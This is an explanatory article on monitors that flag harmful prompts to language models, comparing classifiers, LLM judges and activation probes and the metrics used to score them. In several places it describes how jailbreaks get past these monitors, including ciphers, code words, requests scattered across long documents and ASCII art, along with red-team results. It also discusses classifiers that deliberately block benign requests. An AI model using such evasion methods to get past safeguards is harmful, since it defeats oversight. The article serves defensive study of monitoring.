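# Interpretable feature monitors and trained classifiers for detecting harmful inputs

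## What an input monitor does and how it is scored

An input monitor scores what people send to a language model for signs of harm while the model is in use. Developers run monitors to block or review requests for help with, for example, making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. They also train the model to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model's safeguards fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give the weakness of refusal training as their reason for working on monitors at Google DeepMind.

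A monitor is usually one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on a new model, describes refusals trained into the model, classifiers that work alongside it, and a slower search for abuse after the fact.

### One prompt, from arrival to action

Suppose a student pastes a news article about a ransomware attack on a hospital into a chatbot and asks how the attackers got in. The monitor receives both the article and the question. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for two models the company released in 2026, the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

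Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the language model passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. A layer starts from the vectors of the layer below and mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vectors at the end of the student's question can carry information about the whole request. If a prompt has 500 tokens and each vector has 4,000 entries, a single layer produces two million unlabeled numbers.

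The monitor computes a score from either the input's words or the model's activations. Many designs compute a value for each token, then combine these values into one score for the whole input using a pooling rule, such as taking the average or the maximum. If the score is below a threshold the operator set in advance, the model answers and the user sees no sign of the monitor.

Companies respond differently when a request scores above the threshold. Fable 5 passes the flagged request to a less capable Claude model and shows a notice, or pauses the conversation if the user has turned this switching off. OpenAI sometimes runs an additional automated check, which delays the answer and can end with no answer. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. A company can also let the answer through and look for patterns of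 misuse later. A mistaken flag harms the student much less if it delays the answer by a few seconds than if it leads to a refusal, so the number of mistakes that is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers.

### Four designs

| Design | What it reads | Training | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words of the input | Examples labelled harmful or harmless | The labelling rules and the examples, but not the reasons for a score |
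| LLM judge | The words, plus written instructions | None for this task | The instructions, and any explanation the judge writes |
| Probe | The guarded model's activations | Activations from labelled examples | The weights, which have no names, and often a score per token |
| Feature monitor | Sparse features computed from the activations | Ordinary text for the feature dictionary, usually labelled examples for the decision | Which features fired, what people have named them, and how much each one counted |

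A text classifier is a separate language model that developers fine-tune on labelled examples. An LLM judge is a general language model that is given written instructions but not trained for the task. Kramár and colleagues built their judge by attaching each user prompt to a fixed instruction and reading the model's verdict. Both designs cost money on every request, because a second model has to process the text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the extra computing cost at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku monitors the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

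A probe avoids most of that computation because it reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector. A feature monitor first uses a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It then computes its decision from those entries, which are called features. A feature often fires on a concept that a person can name, like malware.

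A linear probe is hard to interpret, even though it reads the model's internal activations. A probe with 4,000 weights is one learned direction in the space of activations, and its score measures how far a prompt lies along that direction. Training finds the direction that best separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If most of the harmful examples happened to mention pathogens, the direction may partly follow the topic of pathogens, and the probe has no named parts that someone could inspect to discover this.

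*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a monitor's score as a mixture of a judgement about the request and the guarded model's own plan to refuse it, in proportions that nobody can recover from the score. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 models. Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same rate of false alarms. However, the monitors' gain followed each model's refusal decision, so a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing would also lower the monitor's score. This dependence was not visible in the accuracy figures, and Mishra and colleagues found it by comparing models that disagreed about which prompts to refuse.

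A person can at least read a feature monitor's list of features and check whether "refusal" is on it, though the names people give features can be wrong.

### Why a good monitor can be mostly wrong

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful inputs that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also flags every harmless input. OpenAI reports an early recall of 93.5% for the biology safeguards of GPT-5.6 on key prompts written against them by red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). That figure does not show how often the same safeguards would block harmless requests, such as those from biology students.

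Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. It depends on the monitor and on how rare harmful inputs are. They seem to be very rare in real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues treat them as a negligible fraction of it when estimating costs.

If 100 of one million prompts are harmful, a monitor with a 90% true positive rate catches 90 of them and misses 10. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, are correct. The next table keeps the true positive rate at 90% and varies the false positive rate.

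| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged prompts. If every flag means a refusal, the company turns away eleven innocent users for each harmful request it stops. If a flag only sends the prompt to a second, better monitor, that monitor processes 1,090 prompts instead of a million, which is a very good result for a first stage that uses little compute.

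False alarms also add up over a session, and users experience the rate per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the chance that a harmless task sets off at least one alarm when the monitor checks it n times. If each check has a false positive rate p and the checks are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% per check, ten checks give 40%. Even at 0.1% per check, a coding agent that sends 200 requests in an afternoon would have an 18% chance of being interrupted. Real requests from one session resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

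### AUROC and its blind spot

All of these rates depend on the threshold. Researchers often want a measure that does not, and the usual choice is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

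AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score the monitor gives the harmful input and S⁻ is the score it gives the harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

AUROC can be misleading because it averages over every possible threshold, including thousands that no operator would use. Suppose that 1% of the harmless prompts in the earlier set of a million, perhaps homework about computer security, score higher than every harmful prompt, and the other 99% score lower than every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one harmful prompt also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so precision can never exceed 1%.

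A monitor can rank inputs well and still miss many harmful ones at its chosen threshold. Gao tested an activation monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent comes across planted instructions while using its tools, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will follow them. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. That sample is small, just short of the 40 cases Gao had required beforehand for a firm conclusion. The gap was smaller on a benchmark of high-stakes inputs, where a monitor that combined activations with the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% at the 5% setting.

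Cunningham and colleagues use log-space AUROC instead. They plot the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and measure the area only between 0.001 and 0.1. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as much as the range from 0.01 to 0.1, whereas in ordinary AUROC it makes up less than 1% of the horizontal axis. If one scales the area so that a perfect monitor scores 1, it becomes an average of the true positive rate over this range. The imaginary monitor above, with its AUROC of 0.99, catches nothing at false positive rates below 0.01 and everything above that, so its score drops to about 0.5.

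Cunningham and colleagues use a range of false positive rates because they found the true positive rate at a single low one too noisy. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) adopts their measure and the same range. The measure is a clear improvement, but if one in 10,000 prompts is harmful, even a monitor that catches every harmful prompt at the lowest false positive rate in the range would have low precision, and only about 9% of the prompts it flags would be harmful. The measure therefore suits a first-stage filter better than a monitor that blocks people outright.

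An operator still has to pick one threshold. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false positive rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless examples, and the same formula gives about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. The calculation assumes that future traffic resembles the examples, which it may not. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20%.

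### Hard negatives

A false positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the testers chose. The student's question about ransomware is a hard negative, meaning a harmless input that resembles a harmful one. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect and label a set of these, such as requests to explain how a known data breach worked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, had a false positive rate of 0.3% on ordinary short prompts and 14.09% on the hard negatives. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of only 6.71% on the hard negatives, but it missed 16% of short attack prompts, compared with 8.6% for Flash.

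If hard negatives made up 1% of traffic, about a third of all false alarms would come from that 1% at Flash's rates. The people who send these requests, such as security staff, often have the best reasons to ask. False positive rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because they depend on how many hard negatives each test set contains. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their own harmless test set contains many edge cases and should produce far more false alarms than normal traffic would.

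The developer decides how much each kind of mistake should count. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted error, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They wanted the monitor to almost never flag ordinary users' prompts, and accepted that it would sometimes flag questions about security.

### Harmfulness is a policy judgement

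Every measure so far depends on each input having a correct label. That seems fine for a request to write ransomware, but it is much less clear for a lot of biology and security work, because the same knowledge is used for attack and defence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

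For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing malware is prohibited. News and questions about historical vulnerabilities are benign, so blocking the student would count as an error. Penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its systems, is high-risk dual use. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and under what authorization, and a monitor usually cannot determine either from the prompt alone.

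Companies also block some requests that they believe are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a zone of probably benign requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology blocks in its own testing. The same question about lab results could therefore be blocked in June and allowed in August.

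OpenAI has argued that a yes-or-no boundary is poorly suited to dual-use requests, because a general answer can be safe when a detailed one is not. It therefore trained models to limit what they say, and focused less on classifying the user's intent. An input monitor cannot take this approach because it scores the request before the model answers.

Disputed labels also limit what a test can measure. Mishra and colleagues studied 15 models, and every pair disagreed about whether to refuse at least 115 of the test prompts, which gives some idea of how many prompts are open to dispute. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results on their data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, one harmful prompt mislabelled in every thousand labelled harmless could account for all of the false alarms.

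## Classifiers and judges that read the text

Once a developer has decided which requests to block, it has to build that policy into a monitor. It can turn the policy into thousands of labelled examples and train a text classifier on them, or write the policy into the prompt of an LLM judge. A trained classifier is usually faster, but it needs new data and retraining when the policy changes, while a judge needs only an edited prompt.

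### How Anthropic built its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that Anthropic trained to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical weapons. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's output as it is generated.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English. Its harmful subjects include producing nerve agents and getting around export controls. Its harmless subjects include school chemistry, household chemicals and making a sandwich. Ransomware and planning a school shooting also count as harmless, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

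A version of Claude that has not been trained to refuse then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals. The category requested for each example serves as its label, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

Software then translates the examples, paraphrases them, wraps them in known jailbreak templates, changes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and combines these changes. Each example keeps its label, so the classifier learns that a harmful request is still harmful in another language or inside a story. Anthropic also adds ordinary prompts from contractors as harmless examples.

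To train the input classifier, Sharma and colleagues put each conversation inside a template of instructions that ends with the unfinished sentence "The dialog was", and fine-tune a language model to complete it with a verdict of harmful or harmless. They got the best results from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. They suspect that a model already trained to be harmless has learned tendencies about what to block that conflict with the constitution's narrow definition.

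The output classifier gives a score after every token, so it can stop a reply halfway. If z_t is its raw score after token t, and σ converts raw scores to probabilities, the prediction during training is

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max_{τ ≤ t} σ(z_τ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, every token contributes to learning, which keeps training stable. By the end, the prediction is the highest score so far. This matches how Anthropic uses the classifier, since one high score is enough to end the reply.

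Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds last, trying many pairs and choosing the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate for longer conversations, and the whole system had to stay under 5% on single questions. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

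Adding examples from the harmless half of the constitution to the training data improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A classifier that mistakes chemistry homework for weapons work needs a higher threshold to stay within the false positive limits, and a higher threshold lets more attacks through.

### The 2025 results

The headline results come from different systems. Anthropic first built a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it.

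Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. With only Claude's own training as a defense, 14% of these attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even an unguarded model rarely gave a harmful answer.

The figures people usually quote for compute overhead and refusals are for a later system, which used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in tests on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations (about 19 conversations), which was not a statistically significant increase.

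The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from processing inputs, because the average request contained about 19,300 tokens of input and the average reply about 600.

A public demo in February 2025 was a harder test than the synthetic prompts. In the demo, 339 people passed at least one of the eight levels, and they spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four participants later passed all eight, one with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had some advantages they would lack in real life, including automatic feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough. Still, the 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, and attackers do better when they can keep trying.

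The classifiers also affect chemists more than the small average rise in refusals suggests. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be small models' limited knowledge of chemistry.

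Later systems improved on all of this. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

### Harm that neither half shows

An input classifier does not process the model's answer. The prompt is often enough to detect harm, but a message like "go on" is harmless or harmful depending on what came before it and what the model writes next.

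Attackers can exploit this gap. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter a request across a long, ordinary-looking document and rely on the model to reassemble it. No single part of the input looks harmful. In other attacks, the user sets up code words, so that a reply about dangerous chemicals looks like one about food flavorings to a classifier that reads only the output.

Anthropic trained its input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden content. This catches some harmful requests hidden in ciphers, but it also blocks people who are just playing with codes. The company later switched to an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with the prompt.

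### Open guard models

Anthropic's classifiers guard its own models, and outside developers cannot install them elsewhere. Many developers instead use open guard models, which are text classifiers that anyone can download. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Guard models usually cover a broad range of harms, including violence, self-harm and hate speech.

Developers mostly report a score called F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

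F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open version of a constitutional classifier. Its 4-billion-parameter model has an average F1 of 92.1 across seven benchmarks, and its 0.8-billion-parameter model has 90.9. PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of the older guards tested, scored 87.0. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter model that scored 87.7 on another set of benchmarks, where PolyGuard-Qwen scored 89.4. The choice of benchmarks therefore changed PolyGuard-Qwen's score by 2.4 points, more than the gap between some competing models.

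Smaller guards can outscore larger ones. *Exstill* (2026) ran several guards on the same items, and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 points below a 4-billion-parameter guard on English text.

A high F1 can also overstate how well a classifier would perform on real traffic, because benchmarks contain a much larger share of harmful prompts. The larger HaloGuard model has a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 92.2%. If half the test prompts were harmful, those figures would mean a false positive rate of about 7.7%. At that rate, the model's precision would drop to about 0.1% on traffic with one harmful prompt in 10,000.

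*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports false positives separately and also measures speed and cost. It compares 33 guards and judges from 17 developers, and tests input monitoring on 1,100 clearly harmful prompts and 300 clearly harmless ones. The table shows Qwen3Guard, which had the highest detection rate, and the two judges whose results did not differ significantly from Qwen3Guard's. Two other guard models, Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen, also caught about 93% of the harmful prompts, but they did significantly worse than Qwen3Guard in a test that compared verdicts prompt by prompt.

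| Monitor | Type | Harmful prompts caught | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | LLM judge | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 |

The measured false positive rate of 0.0% doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, since a monitor with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 harmless prompts. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, which cause many of the errors in practice.

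Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Users can choose strict mode, the one in the table, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts them as safe. In loose mode, the same model caught only 82.3% of the harmful prompts.

Guard models can do far worse on disguised requests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study, possibly because its training data included the public prompts or similar ones. The new prompts also used context to disguise their requests, whereas the public ones were openly harmful. This second difference may explain why Qwen3Guard did so well in BELLS-O, where many prompts were new but none were disguised.

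Synthetic test prompts can distort scores too. In a first run of BELLS-O, the small judge Ministral 3B caught a suspiciously high 97% of harmful prompts, but another model from its developer, Mistral, had written some of them. After Waibl and colleagues had a different model paraphrase those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

### What an LLM judge does

The instructions for an LLM judge can be very short. Waibl and colleagues asked each model to classify the prompt as harmful or not and to output a 1 or a 0. Other judges return an explanation with their verdict or reason at length before giving it.

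A judge needs no examples of a particular attack because its general training has exposed it to many languages, writing styles and subjects. A specialized detector may instead learn to treat the form of a jailbreak as a sign of harm. Waibl and colleagues tested this by putting harmless requests into jailbreak templates. The median false positive rate on these prompts was 50.4% for specialized detectors and 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and flagged 12.5%.

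This comparison included only five detectors built for jailbreaks and similar attacks, and it left out guard models like Qwen3Guard. An operator who wants to flag anyone using a jailbreak template would also count some of these "false" positives as correct. General models miss some inputs too. When Waibl and colleagues wrote requests as ASCII art (large letters drawn with keyboard characters), 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of them.

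*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study from the same line of work, found that general models with the simplest possible prompt consistently beat specialized commercial products. BELLS-O's results support this for jailbreaks, but on openly harmful requests the best guard models now match the best judges and respond faster.

A trained classifier can still outperform a prompted judge when the policy is narrow and the training data are good. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge in three ways: with instructions alone, with reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 worked examples. Their classifiers, trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more attacks than any of the three judges, added fewer refusals, and cost less. But the researchers ran this comparison on their own system, and the test attacks came from the same team as the training data.

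Cost is the main reason not to put a large judge on every request. An input judge the size of the guarded model would add about 86% to the bill, or about 92% if it reasoned first. These estimates use the average lengths that Sharma and colleagues measured and assume that an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Small judges are much cheaper, and operators that host their own models can lower the cost of any model by running many requests through one machine at once.

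### Judges that follow a written policy

Some companies now train models to apply whatever policy is in the prompt. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two such open models. A developer writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it and gives a label. To change the rules, the developer edits the policy. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

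OpenAI recommends these models when a developer has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when a well-explained label matters more than a fast one. It says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better. Because its own policy-following judge is slow and expensive, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select content for the judge, and sometimes runs the judge after the user has received an answer.

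In OpenAI's main test, the judge received several policies at once and had to be right about all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI trained it from and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal judge. The scores are low partly because the test is so strict. With five policies, for example, a judge that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

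A judge may not follow the policy it receives. *LPG* (2026) tests this by taking content that breaks a rule and deleting that rule from the policy. The verdict should then change from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built for custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason first. Training a model to detect harm can apparently leave it with a fixed standard of harm that overrides the written rules.

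In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by training guards on data in which changing the policy or the behaviour also changes the correct verdict. The guards judge AI agents' actions under policies of 1 to 100 rules. For now, a developer who relaxes a rule should check that the judge has stopped enforcing it.

### How much verdicts vary

Small changes to a judge's instructions can change its decisions a lot, and the same change can make one model more accurate and another less. Waibl and colleagues tested four models with three different prompts on the same 1,400 inputs. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with the shortest prompt and 89.8% with a longer one that listed the categories of harm, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. No single prompt was best for every model, so comparisons that use one prompt for all judges will understate the accuracy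 of some.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how the wording of a judge's prompt affects its ratings of models' replies. Zhang wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and used each one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Depending on the prompt, the judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful. Most of this variation came from surface wording. One stricter set of prompts called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a more lenient set called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

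The effect was largest for copyright, where the share of harmful verdicts moved by 39.6 percentage points. The share moved by 4.3 points for chemical and biological weapons and 3.5 for cybercrime. The smaller shifts are reassuring for monitors that focus on those dangers, although 4.3 points is large relative to the average share of harmful verdicts on weapons, which was 5.5%.

To compare judges with one another, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

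κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance matters because most texts are harmless. Two judges that each called a random 5% of texts harmful would agree on about 90% of them, but their kappa would be 0. In Zhang's study, the average kappa was 0.62 when one model used all 12 prompts, and 0.47 when three models split the prompts.

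A single model can often classify the same text differently when given different versions of the same instructions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a test in which a small Llama model used three versions of its instructions to sort about 2.46 million replies into types such as refusal and compliance. All three versions produced the same label for 75.1% of the replies.

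How much judge models disagree depends heavily on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges to rate users' requests as safe, dual-use or unsafe. No judge rated more than about 7% of requests about violence, crime and similar harms as safe. On requests for financial and other regulated advice, or for automated decisions about people, the share rated safe ranged from 13% for Google's Gemma to 81% for Meta's Llama. Gemma rated most of these requests dual-use. A company that blocked everything not rated safe would block about a fifth of these requests if it used Llama and almost nine-tenths if it used Gemma.

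Judges that agree can still be wrong, since they can share the same mistakes. For *SARSteer* (2025), human annotators checked 500 of an LLM judge's verdicts on models' replies. The judge missed 3 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones. In all 43, the model refused and then explained the danger or suggested something safer, and the judge apparently flagged them because of their topic.

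*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results on replies that models gave under attack, where judges that had done well in ordinary tests performed close to chance when compared with human labels. Attacks often distort a model's replies, and the judges also struggled with replies from models other than those their developers had tested them on. An input judge doesn't read those replies, but attackers distort prompts too, as with the ASCII art.

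## Probes that read the model's activations

A probe saves computation and can draw on a much larger model than any classifier a company would want to run on every request. The guarded model's activations may contain knowledge of chemistry or biology that a small classifier lacks. It is less clear how much of that knowledge a probe can recover, since it is a very simple formula.

### How to train a linear probe

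To train a probe, the developer first runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the guarded model and saves the activations, without changing the model. The files can get large. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) stored about 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations, for less than $10 a month.

Next, the developer chooses a layer. Nobody has a reliable rule for this, so researchers usually train a probe on each of several layers and keep the one that does best on examples left out of training. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got their best results about three-quarters of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4o. The probe in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*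 uses the activations from every layer, joined into one long vector, so the researchers didn't have to choose. It performed worse when they used fewer layers.

A pooling rule then reduces the prompt's vectors to a single vector v. The simplest rule keeps only the last token's vector.

Finally, the developer fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds one weight for each entry of v. The probe's output is

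p = σ(w · v + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, the error on that prompt is

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A harmful prompt with p = 0.9 has an error of 0.1, and one with p = 0.01 has an error of 4.6. The fitting software adjusts w and b to minimize the average error.

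A probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can easily fit coincidences in the data. Developers therefore add a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Cunningham and colleagues also rescaled the activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They used a penalty 100 times as strong for probes trained on averages as for probes trained on a single token.

An even simpler method skips the regression. The developer averages the vectors of the harmful and harmless prompts separately and uses the difference between the two averages as w. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tried this on 12 small models with only 100 examples of each kind. The average AUROC was 0.975, and a more careful way of choosing the direction raised it to 0.982.

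Those two numbers are close, but at a false positive rate of 1% the first method caught 71% of harmful prompts and the second caught 80%. A separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts but caught only 30%. The test prompts were short, cleanly written and in English, so 100 examples may not be enough for harder prompts.

Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction a probe learns depends on the pooling rule. One rule took the maximum of each activation entry over the prompt, and another used only the last token. The resulting directions were 73 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they had nothing in common, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Talking about "the" harm direction in a model is therefore a bit misleading.

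The probes that used the maximum worked about equally well on copies of the models that other people had modified to stop refusing. This is some evidence that probes detect more than that the model is about to refuse, at least for probes that read the user's words rather than the tokens just before the reply.

### Why the extra cost is close to zero

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight. If it reads L layers and each activation vector has d entries, it needs 2Ld operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The model has 46 layers and 4,096 entries per vector, so a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token.

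A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues list different dimensions for the same Gemma model, 62 layers with 5,376 entries each. With those dimensions, the probe would need about 667,000 operations, and the classifier would still need 12,000 times as many. A probe on one layer needs only about 11,000 operations.

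These figures exclude the compute needed to produce the activations, which is fair only if the guarded model is already running on the prompt and the operator's software can read its internal state. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't read that state. The developer also has to collect the labelled examples, which can cost far more than fitting the probe.

### Anthropic's study of re-used activations

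Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with ordinary text classifiers of several sizes. They trained all the probes and classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The prompts were an early version of the training data for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers.

The harmful test prompts came from two sources. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions that software had disguised, partly with methods that did not appear in training. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and the researchers kept only the inputs that had produced a harmful answer. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench.

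The study tested three kinds of probe, which differ in how they handle the tokens of a prompt. In the formulas below, h_t is the activation vector at token t, and the prompt has T tokens.

A **mean probe** averages the vectors:

v = (1/T) Σ h_t

Averaging activations across tokens makes training easy because it turns each prompt into a single vector. However, 20 harmful tokens in a 2,000-token document make up only 1% of the average.

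A **moving-average probe** uses the same training method, but when it screens a prompt it first scores every token separately and then smooths the scores:

s_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

E_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0

The prompt's final score is the highest value that E_t reaches. If one token scores 1 and the rest score 0, the smoothed score peaks at 0.5. If three tokens in a row score 1, it rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe would flag the prompt with the run of three but not the one with the single token.

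A **suffix probe** adds some text to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the last token of that text:

v = h_T

The added text is a question about whether the conversation contains information that could enable biological harm, with a note that the harm may be hidden, for example by writing "cake recipe" for anthrax. This is meant to make the model gather the relevant information at the point where it is about to answer. The guarded model has to process the extra text, so this probe takes more compute than the other two and can delay the reply.

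As an alternative to a probe, Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the guarded model's final layer to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". This classifier shares all earlier layers with the guarded model, which still uses its original final layer to answer users.

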